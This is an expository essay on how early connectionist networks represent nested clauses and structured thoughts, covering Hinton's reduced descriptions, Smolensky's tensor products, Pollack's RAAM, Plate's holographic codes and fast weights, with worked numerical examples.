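A network can avoid duplicating its knowledge of letter shapes by reading letters one at a time. In Hinton's second design, a single module holds all of this knowledge. A separate attention mechanism selects a position in the word, sends the strokes found there to the module, and keeps track of the position. When the module recognizes an H in second place, the unit for H as the second letter switches on and stays on while the module moves to the next position. The network still has 104 such units, but they no longer need to store letter shapes.

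A network that uses one module repeatedly to recognize letters can't recognize them all simultaneously. Hinton presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If knowledge is in the connections, a network can either capture a regularity once, in a module that it reuses, or recognize many things in parallel with many modules.

In 1986, McClelland, in *The Programmable Blackboard Model of Reading*, proposed a way to have both, by copying the knowledge while the network is reading. He disliked repeated connections because they dedicate a lot of hardware to one task, and because whatever the network learns about a letter in one position is unavailable in the others. His modules have connections without fixed strengths. Each connection multiplies the activity of the sending unit by a signal from a central store, so the store in effect sets the weight. Recognition then works as follows:

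1. The letters in every module activate matching letter units in the central store.
2. Fixed connections in the store activate the words that contain those letters.
3. Each of these words turns on the connections needed to recognize it, in all the modules at once.
4. Each module uses these connections to identify its own word.

McClelland simulated two modules that read four-letter words from a 32-word vocabulary. Each module had 16 letter units and 32 word units, joined by 512 programmable connections, and the central store used 512 units to control those connections. The modules could read two words at once using a single permanent store of word knowledge.

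They also made mistakes, because the store receives the letters from both modules mixed together. If one module sees SAND and the other sees LANE, the store turns on the connections for LAND and SANE just as strongly, and a module may report either of those words instead. People make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Michael Mozer that McClelland describes, people briefly saw two such words and had to report one of them. Mozer adjusted the exposure time so that they got about 70% right, and nearly half of their errors included a letter from the other word.

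With this scheme, a network could process the clauses about Bill and John in separate modules, and the outer clause would never lose its state. Hinton called the scheme "clever but inefficient". McClelland considered the recursive structure of sentences a challenge for future work, and two problems seem likely. First, a module of 1,000 fully connected units would need a million programmable connections, although McClelland argues that modules can be fairly small because they only need connections for the patterns currently in use. Second, if a store mixed the two clauses together, the network might sometimes attribute Bill's annoyance to John.

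Hinton suggested using the single module to train the units that record its results. These units could have their own connections to the image and learn to predict what the module will find. This transfers the knowledge gradually during learning, which is much less demanding than transferring it during recognition. It should work well for skills that people practise constantly, such as recognizing letters, but it is less promising for a clause in an unusual position or at an unusual depth, where the parallel units would have had little practice.

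### Reduced descriptions

Hinton proposed sharing hardware across levels that require much the same knowledge, such as sentences and the clauses inside them. Sharing one module between letters and words would achieve little, since they require different kinds of knowledge. At any moment, the whole main network represents one object. Some units describe the object's overall properties, and for each role, a separate group of units describes the part that fills it. If attention shifts to one of the parts, the whole network represents that part instead. Hinton compares this to a window that moves up and down the hierarchy.

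"John disliked Mary" therefore has two different patterns. When the network attends to Bill, the clause is a small pattern in the group for what annoyed him. When it attends to the clause itself, the clause fills the network, and John and Mary have the small patterns. Hinton calls the small pattern a reduced description. It works like a pointer, but unlike the arbitrary address 740, it also contains information about what it stands for. For example, it might indicate that the clause is about hostility between two people, which would be enough to judge whether Bill is likely to be annoyed. Computer addresses can also carry a little information about their contents. If a machine keeps one type of record in the top half of its memory and another type in the bottom half, the first digit of an address shows the type.

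The scheme suits slow neurons with many connections. The network computes mostly by settling into a stable pattern that fits both the input and the weights. It needs to expand a reduced description only a few times a second, and Hinton suggests that each expansion may correspond to a step in a train of thought. He published a longer version of the paper in 1990 as *Mapping Part-Whole Hierarchies into Connectionist Networks*. *Inference and reasoning* (pinouchon, 2016) quotes a passage in which Hinton calls reaching a conclusion in a single settling "intuitive" inference.

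To move down the hierarchy, the network uses extra units to expand the reduced description of the clause into the full one. Hinton admits that this is slow and cumbersome. Moving back up is harder. The network first has to compress the full description of the clause into a reduced one. Then it has to recreate the pattern for the outer sentence, which requires some form of working memory.

Reduced descriptions make this memory necessary even where a computer could do without it. A computer can write the address 740 into Bill's record before it reads the clause, since any free address will do, and never has to return to that record. A reduced description depends on the clause's meaning, so the network can't produce the final version until it has processed the clause. Even though "Mary" is the last word of the sentence about Bill, the network still has to go back to Bill and fill in what annoyed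 him.

### How deeply people embed clauses

The number of outer states a model must save depends on how deeply people embed clauses. Rumelhart and McClelland, whom Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, gave an example of centre-embedding, in which each inner clause interrupts the clause around it: "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man, and the man moved, but hardly anyone can work this out while listening. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a theory of language does not need a mechanism for processing such sentences flawlessly, and denied that recursion is essential to human thought.

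Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the trouble people have with some recursive sentences comes from limited memory, not recursion. People easily understand "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", even when the sentence goes on to say that the rat lived in Jack's house. To deny that people's abilities are recursive, Rumelhart and McClelland would have to show that people can't understand any recursive structures, which is false. Fodor and Pylyshyn also read them as conceding that networks could handle recursion only by implementing a Classical machine. If so, evidence of recursion in thought would be evidence for a Classical mind.

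This is a good defence of recursive grammar, but the sentence about Jack's house is a poor test of memory. Each new clause comes at the end of the previous one (right-branching), so the listener never has to resume an unfinished clause. *Memory Limits in Sentence Processing*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, makes the same point about left-corner parsing, a method of working out a sentence's structure as the words arrive. A left-corner parser needs to hold several partial structures only for centre-embedding. It needs to hold just one for a right-branching phrase such as "big pretty blue flowers" or a left-branching one such as "Kim's brother's friend's car".

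Some of Fodor and Pylyshyn's other examples are harder to dismiss. A simplified version of one is "What did the girl that the children liked promise to read?" The listener has to remember both "what" and "the girl" throughout the clause about the children, and does so easily. So people can deal with one interruption.

Corpus studies, which count structures in large collections of real text and speech, suggest that people rarely deal with more than a few levels of embedding. The deepest centre-embedding in written European languages has three levels, and in speech even two levels are almost absent. Researchers have also proposed limits of one and two, though deep embeddings are so rare that finding them may take a very large collection. Right-branching sentences go somewhat deeper. *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, which draws on texts in English, Finnish, German and Swedish, reports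 that people avoid going more than three levels below the main clause in simple styles and more than five in complex ones. Each level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth, so clauses at the fourth level are roughly 340 times rarer than those at the first.

Experiments show how understanding breaks down when a sentence is interrupted twice. English readers tend to prefer a sentence with a missing verb, such as "The letter that the lawyer who the firm hired arrived late", to the grammatical version, which has "wrote" after "hired". How well readers cope probably depends partly on practice, as well as on the size of memory. English readers may forget that another verb is due, but German readers don't show this preference in their own language, and a simple recurrent network can reproduce both results because its training on the two languages differs.

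Short-term memory may hold as few as three or four separate items. Schuler, AbdelRahman and colleagues (2010) showed in *Broad-Coverage Parsing Using Human-Like Memory Constraints* that a parser can still process a broad range of sentences within this limit.

A model of human language should reliably save its state for one outer clause while it processes the clause inside it. It should make frequent errors when it has to save two states, and save three only rarely, mostly in writing. A model that handled ten nested clauses perfectly might be better engineering, but it would describe people less accurately.

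Right-branching sentences are a problem for Hinton's scheme. If the network must return to every outer clause with a reduced description of the inner one, it needs to save up to five states for the deepest right-branching sentences in the corpora. These sentences should also be about as hard for the network as centre-embedded sentences of the same depth, but people find them much easier. A possible answer is that people do not combine everything in such a sentence into a single meaning. Someone who hears about Jack's house can understand that the dog chased the cat and then move on to what the cat did. This answer is less convincing for the sentence about Bill, because its main point is what annoyed him.

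### Is copying implausible?

A network can preserve its state for the outer sentence in three broad ways. It can process the inner clause in a duplicate of itself, copy its activity vector to other units, or store the state by temporarily changing its connections, as Hinton suggested in 1988. For a network of 1,000 fully connected units, each duplicate adds a million connections, which must acquire the same knowledge as the originals. Copying the activity takes only 1,000 extra units for each saved state, plus the connections that carry the pattern there and back. Temporarily changing the existing connections requires no extra units to store the pattern.

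Duplicating the network on demand is the hardest of these to reconcile with biology. A parse tree is a diagram that divides a sentence or scene into parts, with a node for each. Hinton (2021) observes in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* that a real neural network can't assign a group of neurons to a node whenever it needs one. What a neuron does depends on its incoming and outgoing weights, which can't all change quickly. A computer can use any blank piece of memory to store a record about a room, but neurons that have learned nothing about rooms can't immediately start recognizing them.

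Hinton's 2021 solution was to provide the duplicates in advance. In GLOM, a design he describes as imaginary, every location in an image has its own column of units, and all the columns have the same weights. He compares this to every cell in the body carrying the whole genome. However, GLOM's weights may differ between levels of the hierarchy, so knowledge about a real room would not necessarily apply to a room in a picture.

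Hinton's point about neurons and weights counts against copying knowledge but not against copying activity, which is a much smaller task. In 1988, he called a separate group of working-memory units the "obvious" way to save an outer state and raised no biological objection to it. The case against copying activity has to rest on the machinery it would require: spare units, connections that can transfer a pattern intact, and a way of selecting the right copy later.

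The brain probably has enough units to save these states. Saving three states of a 1,000-unit network takes 3,000 units, and the brain has billions of neurons. A more serious requirement is that the spare units keep their patterns steady while the main network works on something else. But people can remember a phone number while they look for a pen, so the brain must have some way of keeping information during other work, though not necessarily through continued activity.

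Transferring a pattern intact seems to require very precise wiring, with each of the 1,000 units connected to its own partner in the store and back again. But the stored pattern doesn't have to look like the original. Suppose the outgoing connections scramble the activity vector a by multiplying it by a matrix S, so that the store holds S a. If S loses no information, return connections with the weights S⁻¹ recover the original exactly:

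S⁻¹ (S a) = a.

A network could learn approximate return connections by training on its own patterns. Hinton's scheme already depends on learning something harder, how to compress a full description into a much smaller one and expand it again. The main risk is that the learned connections would work well only for familiar states, and the state halfway through a sentence is often new.

Selecting the right copy requires gates that can open or close many connections together. McClelland notes that neurons could act as such gates if one signal brought a neuron close to its threshold and a second signal made it fire. The network may not need addresses, because inner clauses end before outer ones. The groups of spare units could form a chain, in which each new state pushes the older ones one group along and each completed clause moves them back. Every transfer would add some error, so the outermost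 clauses would accumulate the most. The movable window also has to route different patterns to the same units at different times, so the need for routing is hardly a reason to accept the window but reject copying.

Implausibility is therefore a strong objection to duplicating a network's knowledge on demand, but a weak one to saving one to three activity vectors. The amount of hardware needed to copy those vectors is not enough to rule copying out, but the objection would be stronger if neuroscientists showed that the relevant parts of the brain lack pathways for moving and restoring patterns.

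Copying also has an advantage over methods that put the outer state away completely. In "Mary put the book John left on the table", most readers take "on the table" to describe where Mary put the book. With "read" in place of "put", the same words describe where John left it. So the outer verb affects how people understand the words after the inner verb, which is easier to explain if the outer state stays active during the inner clause.

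The network may not need a separate group of units for every saved state. Hinton pointed out that one group could hold several states at once if the network first recoded them so that their patterns could be added together and still be told apart.

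## Whole structures in one activity vector: tensor products and compressed codes

If a network simply adds the activity vectors for John and the girl, it gets the same total for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so the total doesn't record who loves whom. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, described a way to recode the vectors before adding them so that the total keeps this information. His work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He wanted networks to have structured representations without merely implementing symbolic programs, because he thought networks that did so would be just as brittle as the programs themselves.

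### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky treats a structure as a set of roles and the items that fill them. In "John loves the girl", John fills the agent role and the girl fills the patient role. One group of units holds a vector f for the filler, and another holds a vector r for the role. A third group, the binding units, has one unit for every pair of filler unit and role unit, and each binding unit's activity is the product of the activities of its pair. The binding units therefore hold the outer product f rᵀ. Smolensky uses the more general term tensor product because the operation extends to three or more vectors. To represent a whole sentence, the network adds up its bindings:

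S = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Suppose the vector for John is (5, 0, 10) and the vector for the girl is (0, 5, 10), where the large third component might indicate a person. The agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role is (0.8, −0.6). The role vectors are orthogonal and have length one. The example leaves out the verb, which would have its own role, because it adds the same amount to both sentences.

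| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John as agent | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (6, 8) |
| The girl as patient | (0, 0) | (4, −3) | (8, −6) |
| Sum: "John loves the girl" | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | (14, 2) |
| The girl as agent | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| John as patient | (4, −3) | (0, 0) | (8, −6) |
| Sum: "The girl loves John" | (4, −3) | (3, 4) | (14, 2) |

The two sentences now have different codes. To find the agent of "John loves the girl", the network multiplies that sentence's matrix by the agent vector. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and the other rows give 0 and 10, so the result is (5, 0, 10), the vector for John. Multiplying by the patient vector instead gives (0, 5, 10), the vector for the girl. With the other sentence's matrix, the two results swap.

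If the role vectors overlap, recall suffers from interference, as in an associative memory. Smolensky proves that the network can still recover every filler exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. To recover the agent, it has to use a different vector from the agent role itself, one whose scalar product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. If the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0.6, 0.8), that vector is (1, −0.75).

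Many older schemes are special cases of the tensor product scheme. If each role vector has only one active unit, the binding units fall into separate groups, one for agents and one for patients, and each group contains a copy of its filler. If each filler also has only one active unit, the result resembles the word-recognition network with a separate unit for H in each position. When fillers and roles are both distributed, every binding unit can take part in every binding.

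Tensor products also deal with Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that the features John-agent and John-patient have nothing in common. Both bindings contain the vector for John as a factor, and recall produces the same pattern on the same filler units whether he was agent or patient. Anything the network has learned about that pattern applies in both cases.

A network can even act on the roles without recovering the fillers. Smolensky shows how to take a structure apart using operations that change the role vectors and leave the fillers alone, and the same kind of operation can swap the agent and patient of a sentence. The matrix with rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96) swaps the agent and patient vectors. If the network multiplies each row of "John loves the girl" by this matrix, (3, 4) becomes (4, −3), (4, −3) becomes (3, 4), and (14, 2) stays the same. The result is the code for "the girl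 loves John". Because the matrix depends only on the roles, it works for every sentence of this form, including sentences about people the network has never encountered.

### Nested clauses and the number of units

Agent and patient roles alone cannot keep two clauses apart, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to unordered sets of features. The summed vector for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would not show whom John loves. Smolensky notes the same confusion when a network adds the codes for two pairs of letters. The remedy is to give the roles structure too, so that Mary fills the role "patient of the first clause". Her binding is then the product of three vectors, for Mary, the patient role and the first clause.

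This takes many units when clauses are nested. With 50 components for each filler and 10 for each role, a simple sentence needs 50 × 10 = 500 binding units. A clause inside that sentence needs 5,000, and a clause inside that clause needs 50,000. Each further level multiplies the number by ten, so a clause five levels below the main one, about the limit in complex written styles, would need 50 million. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, reports that Smolensky suggested a hard limit on depth, such as four levels. Four levels, counting the main clause, would still take 500,000 units.

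Smolensky also considers a network with a fixed number of role units, in which every position in a structure has its own random role vector. As structures get longer, interference increases and recall gets gradually worse, with no sharp limit. He calls this graceful saturation. He estimates that a network with 1,000 role units can hold about 40 bindings before the combined errors are as large as the filler, and this number grows only with the square root of the number of role units. He describes the estimate as very conservative, because it adds up errors that would partly cancel.

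In a tree structure, the role of each item can record the path to it from the top, such as "right, then left". Smolensky shows that a fixed matrix can extract a branch as a tree in its own right by removing the first step from every path. This takes a single pass through one layer of connections. The extracted clause "John disliked Mary" then has the code it would have as a main clause, so whatever the network has learned about main clauses applies to it.

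This solves part of the recursion problem, since the network no longer needs separate knowledge for embedded clauses. But the extracted clause has to appear on one group of units, and the outer sentence, about Bill, must stay active on another group until the network has dealt with the clause.

Smolensky also shows how to operate a stack with tensor products. A network could use such a stack to save its interrupted states, with each state as a filler and its place in the stack as its role. But recovering three arbitrary states exactly requires three independent role vectors, each with at least three components. For a network of 1,000 units, that comes to 3,000 binding units, as many as three separate copies would take. The states can share units, but this reduces the total only if the network tolerates some interference.

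Smolensky points out that adding products to the binding units is mathematically the same as storing associations in connection strengths by Hebb's rule. But he keeps the products as activity so that the rest of the network can process the pattern as a whole.

### Do the constituents cause anything?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) argued that tensor products have the wrong kind of parts. In a Classical machine, the symbol for John is present whenever the whole expression is, so it can affect what happens next. In a tensor product, only the activity levels of the binding units are physically present. The third row of the example is (14, 2), and no unit in that row has the activity of 6 or 8 that John contributed as agent. Fodor and McLaughlin regarded such components as imaginary and therefore unable to cause anything.

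This is true of the units but proves less than it seems to. A radio aerial carries one voltage, the sum of the signals from every station in range, and no part of it carries one station's signal alone. A tuned circuit can still respond to a single station, and its output changes when that station's broadcast changes. Similarly, if Bill replaces John in the sentence, multiplying by the agent vector yields Bill's vector. The matrix that reverses sentences even responds correctly to structure without John's vector ever appearing by itself.

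Smolensky replied at length with a later theory. As Fodor (1997) describes it in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, mental representations are activity vectors that encode Classical trees. Smolensky accepted that the trees play no causal role and that the weights and activity levels determine each output, but he argued that the trees explain why the outputs are right for every combination of fillers. Fodor was not persuaded, and subtitled his article "Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work".

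Smolensky has the stronger argument about causes. Someone who knew every weight in the reversing matrix could predict each output but might miss why it works for all names. However, the more his explanation depends on trees, the more it resembles the Classical one, and the easier it is for Fodor to call the network an implementation of a Classical system. Smolensky's account differs most from the Classical one in the errors it predicts. A tensor product network should confuse items whose roles have similar vectors and get gradually worse as structures grow, whereas a machine that stores exact symbols on a tape would do neither.

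Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection was that a designer could have wired the same architecture to be unsystematic. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the relevant alternatives are different upbringings, not different wirings. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, but this has no bearing on whether it is a law that human minds are systematic. Connectionists therefore need to identify a property that makes a network systematic, and then show that networks acquire it under any reasonable conditions of development. Chalmers conceded that they had done only the first, because psychologists still understood so little about development.

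Hadley observed that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis is correct, probably no existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's. He argued that some networks have the same kind of necessity as Classical systems.

Tensor products are a good example. The binding units multiply whatever patterns they receive, so a network that can bind John to the agent role and the girl to the patient role can also do the reverse without any new connections. It would need extra machinery to prevent it. The codes for the four possible sentences also obey an equation:

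(John loves John) + (the girl loves the girl) = (John loves the girl) + (the girl loves John).

For any linear network that takes these codes as input, the outputs must satisfy the same equation, so its responses to three of the sentences determine its response to the fourth. Smolensky treats this kind of dependence as a limitation because an associative memory cannot associate arbitrary responses with all four codes. The dependence is an advantage for explaining systematicity, although a nonlinear network need not have it.

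This assumes that John and the girl are represented by patterns on the same filler units and that either pattern can be bound to either role. The Classical explanation needs an equivalent assumption about noun phrases, so the two theories are about equal on this point.

### Pollack's learned codes

A network can avoid the growth in units by compressing every structure, however large, into a vector of the same length. This would give Hinton's reduced descriptions a concrete form. In *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, Pollack trained networks to learn such codes, using a design he called recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM.

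A RAAM for two-branched trees has a compressor, which turns two patterns of k units into one pattern of k units, and a reconstructor, which turns that pattern back into two. To encode "John disliked Mary", the compressor first combines "disliked" and "Mary", then combines the result with "John". The reconstructor works in the opposite order, splitting off "John" first. Training adjusts both parts together until the reconstructor's output matches the compressor's input. The network produces the codes for phrases, so the patterns it has to reproduce change as its weights change.

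Pollack first trained a RAAM with ten-unit codes on seven trees made of grammatical categories such as noun, verb and preposition. Phrases of the same type ended up with similar codes, although the trees did not label phrase types. One unit seemed to distinguish sentences from everything else.

A larger RAAM, with 16-unit codes, learned three-branched trees such as the one for "Pat thought that John knew that Mary loved John". It could represent all 16 combinations of "X loved Y" in which X and Y are each John, Mary, Pat or "man". Pollack then trained a separate network to turn the code for "X loved Y" directly into the code for "Y loved X". After training on 12 of the 16 combinations, the network converted the other four correctly.

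The method is weak on deeply nested structures. Training teaches the reconstructor to undo one compression at a time. To reach an inner clause, it has to decode its own reconstruction of a pattern, which works only if that reconstruction is close enough to the original. Words in the innermost clause go through the most steps, so they are the most exposed to accumulated error. Codes higher in the tree also have to fit more words into the same 16 units, which hold three words for "Mary loved John" but seven for the sentence about Pat.

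Pollack illustrates the limit with a RAAM that compresses two numbers into one. As the single number varies, the reconstructed pairs trace a curve through a square. To reach more pairs, the curve must wind more tightly, so a small error in the code can produce the wrong pair. The ten-unit network could represent only 32 new trees. The larger network could represent many more trees than it was trained on, but not the unlimited number that linguists have in mind. Plate adds that training is slow and that success with new items and structures varies widely.

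### Plate's holographic codes

Plate's method, holographic reduced representations, needs no training to form its codes. It binds a role vector c to a filler vector x by circular convolution, which produces a vector t of the same length:

tⱼ = Σₖ cₖ xⱼ₋ₖ.

The subscripts wrap around, so for vectors of three components, t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂. Plate describes the operation as a compressed outer product. The outer product of two 512-component vectors has 262,144 entries, and circular convolution sums these in groups to give 512. Because the result is the same length as the originals, it can serve as the filler in another binding. A whole sentence can therefore fill a role in a larger sentence without requiring more units.

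To recover x, the network convolves t with a rearranged version of c, which keeps the first component in place and reverses the order of the rest. If the vectors' components are random, with a mean of zero and a suitable spread, this gives x plus noise. The noise is usually too great to use the result directly, so a separate clean-up memory stores every item the network might need to recover and returns the one most similar to the noisy vector.

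Plate is explicit that the code contains enough information to recognize items but not enough to reconstruct them accurately. Identifying three pairs drawn from 1,024 known items takes slightly less than 60 bits, and a vector of 512 numbers holds that comfortably. His approximate formula for k pairs, m known items and an error probability of q is

n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴).

For three pairs, 1,024 items and a 1% chance of error, the required vector length n is about 365. This length grows roughly in proportion to the number of bindings, which is a great improvement on the tensor product, which grows tenfold with each level.

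Plate tested the method with 512-component vectors for six sentences, including "Mark ate the fish" and "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". He convolved each sentence's vector with the inverse of a role, or with the inverses of two roles in succession for the inner clause. He then compared the result with every item in the clean-up memory, using the scalar product as the score.

| Item to recover | Best match | Runner-up |
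|---|---|---|
| Who ate, in the simple sentence | Mark, 0.62 | John, 0.47 |
| What he ate, in the simple sentence | the fish, 0.69 | fish in general, 0.44 |
| Who ate, in the inner clause | Mark, 0.27 | Paul, 0.23 |
| What he ate, in the inner clause | the fish, 0.39 | fish in general, 0.24 |

Every answer was correct, but Mark's lead over the next person fell from 0.15 to 0.04. Much of this loss comes from how Plate built the codes. Each sentence is the sum of three vectors, scaled back to a length of about one, so a filler's strength falls by a factor of about 1.7 at each level. Two levels further down, the expected score would be about 0.11, while unrelated vectors with this many elements typically score about 0.04 above or below zero by chance.

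Plate avoided most of the loss by decoding in stages. He first recovered the inner clause, which scored 0.63 against 0.46 for the next-best match, and replaced it with the clean version from memory. He could then extract Mark as easily as from the simple sentence. This worked because the clean-up memory already contained "Mark ate the fish". Someone who hears a new clause has no such entry in memory, and Plate says that new chunks must be added to it. A network that understands new sentences in this way therefore needs a memory that can store whole clauses within moments of encountering them.

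The same difficulty affects interrupted states. Plate describes a stack in which each new item goes on top and every older item is convolved once more with a fixed vector p. Removing the top item undoes one convolution for the others, but only approximately, so repeated use corrupts the lower items unless p is chosen carefully. The system must also identify the top item in the clean-up memory before removing it. The state a network reaches halfway through the sentence about Bill may be new, and then the clean-up memory would not contain it.

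Circular convolution can also lose structure, because it gives the same result whatever the order of the vectors. The object of the agent therefore has the same role vector as the agent of the object. For example, if A, B, C and D are events, "A's causing B caused C to cause D" has the same code as "A's causing C caused B to cause D". Giving each verb its own role vectors removes many of these confusions, but not this one, because the same verb occurs at both levels. Plate suggests variants of convolution in which order matters.

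A network can get some information from a holographic code without unpacking it, which is one advantage Hinton wanted from reduced descriptions. In Plate's test, the codes for "John saw Mark" and "John saw the fish" had a similarity of 0.71. The similarity was only 0.33 between the codes for "John saw the fish" and "the fish saw John", which have the same parts in different roles.

### Does Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument prove too much?

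In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), Chalmers argued that such models were always possible because Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against them contains a logical flaw. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend their conclusion about networks with one unit per concept to networks that use patterns over many units. Since every network uses one or the other, this would mean that no network can have structured representations. Yet everyone agrees that networks that implement Classical machines can have them. The argument makes no exception for these networks, so something in it must be wrong.

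He compares it to a scientist's proof that life could not have arisen on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, the scientist replies that she has shown that life arose nowhere else. But if nothing in the proof made an exception for the Earth, adding one afterwards does not fix the proof, and any change that allows for life on Earth may also allow for life on other planets.

Chalmers argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn go wrong when they move from single units to patterns over many units. They are right that such a pattern can lack internal structure, but they would need to show that it must lack it. They also assume that each concept stays tied to its own set of units. But in a tensor product, the representation of John affects the binding units differently depending on his role, and in a RAAM, the pattern for a word changes with its position in the tree.

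Defenders can read Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument differently, as Chalmers acknowledges. On this reading, only systems with Classical constituents can have structured thoughts, so a network can have them only by implementing a Classical system. The exception for implementations is then part of the argument from the start. Chalmers objects that this assumes the point in dispute, that only Classical constituents make structured thought possible.

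The broader reading is fairer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who plainly intended the exception, so Chalmers's brief argument does not refute their position. But it does show that their discussion of simple networks cannot settle the matter, and they need a separate reason to think that every network with structured representations is Classical underneath. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* judges their argument similarly, but maintains that the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, Chalmers and others do not refute its conclusion. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major supporter of the Classical view had conceded in print by 1994 that connectionists had met the challenge.

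Chalmers also disputes how much would follow if connectionist networks had to implement a Classical system to explain structured thought. He imagines two behaviourists who tell the first cognitive psychologists that any theory of mind must account for conditioning, and that cognitive psychology is therefore only a way to implement behaviourism. Conditioning is real but only a small part of the mind. Chalmers says the same of compositionality, which seems to matter relatively little for perception, movement or judgements of similarity. This is a good defence of connectionism as a research programme, but it does not answer the original question about thought.

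### From active to passive without unpacking

Chalmers accepts that a network that always extracts the parts of a code before using them is essentially implementing a Classical process. He therefore tested whether a network could transform the compressed code for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", directly into the code for its passive form, "Michael is loved by John".

1. With five choices each for subject, verb and object, he made 125 active sentences and the 125 matching passive ones.
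2. He trained a RAAM on all 250, until it could compress each one into a 13-unit code and decode it correctly.
3. He trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the codes of 75 active sentences into the codes of their passive versions.
4. He gave this network the codes of the other 50 active sentences and used the RAAM to decode its output.

All 50 came out as the correct passive sentences, and conversion from passive to active was equally accurate. A network that had only memorized 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the rest, so this one had learned something general about the structure of the codes. The result also answers Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a process can respond to structure only if the constituents are explicitly present. But without examining the 13 hidden units, we cannot rule out that the network separated the names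 there in some recoded form.

The test was also easier than the perfect score suggests. The RAAM had already seen every test sentence, so only the transformation was new. Each name would have appeared about 15 times as subject and 15 times as object among the 75 active training sentences, so the network never had to handle a familiar name in an unfamiliar position. Chalmers himself says the training was unrealistic, since people can learn the passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

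Chalmers's RAAM generalized poorly when he trained it on only a sample of the sentences. Niklasson and Linaker (2000), in *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, traced this to his use of a separate unit for each word. They used distributed patterns that captured what different kinds of word have in common, and reached 100% after training on only 30% of the sentences. But these patterns supplied in advance some of the knowledge that nouns belong together. Chrisman (2002, dating from 1991), in *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation*, pointed out that the RAAM also learns its codes without regard to what the network will later do with them, so they may not suit the task.

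Chalmers's sentences all had a single verb, so his results do not show how the method would handle an embedded clause. A RAAM can encode one, as Pollack's did. But the second network might not be able to turn "Bill knows that John loves Michael" into "Bill knows that Michael is loved by John". It has learned to convert the code for "John loves Michael" as a complete sentence. In the longer sentence, the compressor has combined that code with "Bill" and "knows", producing a different pattern from the one the network learned to convert.

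The network could learn a separate transformation for clauses at each depth, but it would then have to learn the passive again each time. Alternatively, it could decode the longer sentence, convert the inner clause with the transformation it already has, and compress everything again. To do this, it must store the patterns for "Bill" and "knows" somewhere while it converts the clause about John and Michael.

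## Hinton and Plaut's proposal to save an interrupted state in fast weights

A network that has to remember "Bill" and "knows" while it works on a clause about John and Michael could store them in its connections. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, pointed out that connectionist models had usually stored temporary memories in the activity of units, even when modelling short-term memory. Yet biologists were finding that the strength of a single synapse, the junction between two neurons, changes on many time-scales.

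### Two weights on one connection

Hinton and Plaut gave every connection a fast weight as well as the usual slow one. The fast weight changes more quickly and continually shrinks toward zero, so its size depends only on the recent past. The connection's effective strength is the sum of the two weights. For example, a slow weight of 0.8 and a fast weight of −0.3 give an effective strength of 0.5. If the fast weight loses 10% of its value at each step and nothing renews it, then after seven steps it is about −0.14 and the effective strength has risen to 0.66.

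The fast weights therefore form a temporary overlay on the slow ones. Hinton and Plaut listed four uses that people had suggested for it:

- storing a new association in a single trial, if the network needs it only briefly
- binding several features into one object for a short time, or finding a rough match between two structured domains
- "truly recursive processing"
- reducing the damage that new learning does to old knowledge, by a method they left for another paper

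The binding idea came from Christoph von der Malsburg and Jerome Feldman. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), von der Malsburg argued that conventional brain theory had no way to express relations between active cells. If the cells for red, green, square and circle are all active, nothing indicates which shape is red. He proposed that synapses switch rapidly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, depending on whether the signals of the two cells they connect match in their fine timing. Cells that represent parts of the same object could then form a temporary network. Von der Malsburg and Schneider (1986) applied the theory to separating sounds, and acknowledged that they had to postulate the switching as a new physiological function.

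In *Rochester Connectionist Papers* (1985), Feldman, Ballard and colleagues called Feldman's 1982 paper on the subject the basic reference on "dynamic links" and on short- and long-term changes in memory. These links may not have been fast weights in Hinton and Plaut's sense. In a correction to the paper, *Dynamic Connections in Neural Networks* (1983), Feldman listed separate states for the units at the ends of a link and for the units in between, which suggests that a link was a path through other units.

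Irie and Gershman note that von der Malsburg multiplied the slow weight by the fast one, whereas Hinton and Plaut added them. Multiplying can only open or close a connection that already has some strength, but an added fast weight can link two patterns that the network has never seen together. Saving an interrupted state may require such a link when the network is halfway through a new sentence.

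### A program that drew letters

The idea of using fast weights for recursion was about 14 years old in 1987. Hinton described its origin in an interview about the history of AI at the University of Edinburgh, where he became a graduate student in 1972 (Galanos and Hinton, 2024). Other students told him that neural networks were no good because they couldn't do recursion, which they considered the essence of intelligence. Hinton thought there must be a way, but he wanted the recursive call to use the same neurons and weights as the procedure that made it. He also objected that saving the caller's state as activity would take five copies of everything for five levels of recursion, which he called "biologically crazy".

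Hinton's program drew capital letters stroke by stroke, given a size, a position and one of four orientations. It needed no recursion until Hinton defined a capital I as a capital T with a stroke across the bottom. To draw an I, the program had to put the I aside, draw a T with the same units, then recover the size, position and orientation of the I and draw the last stroke.

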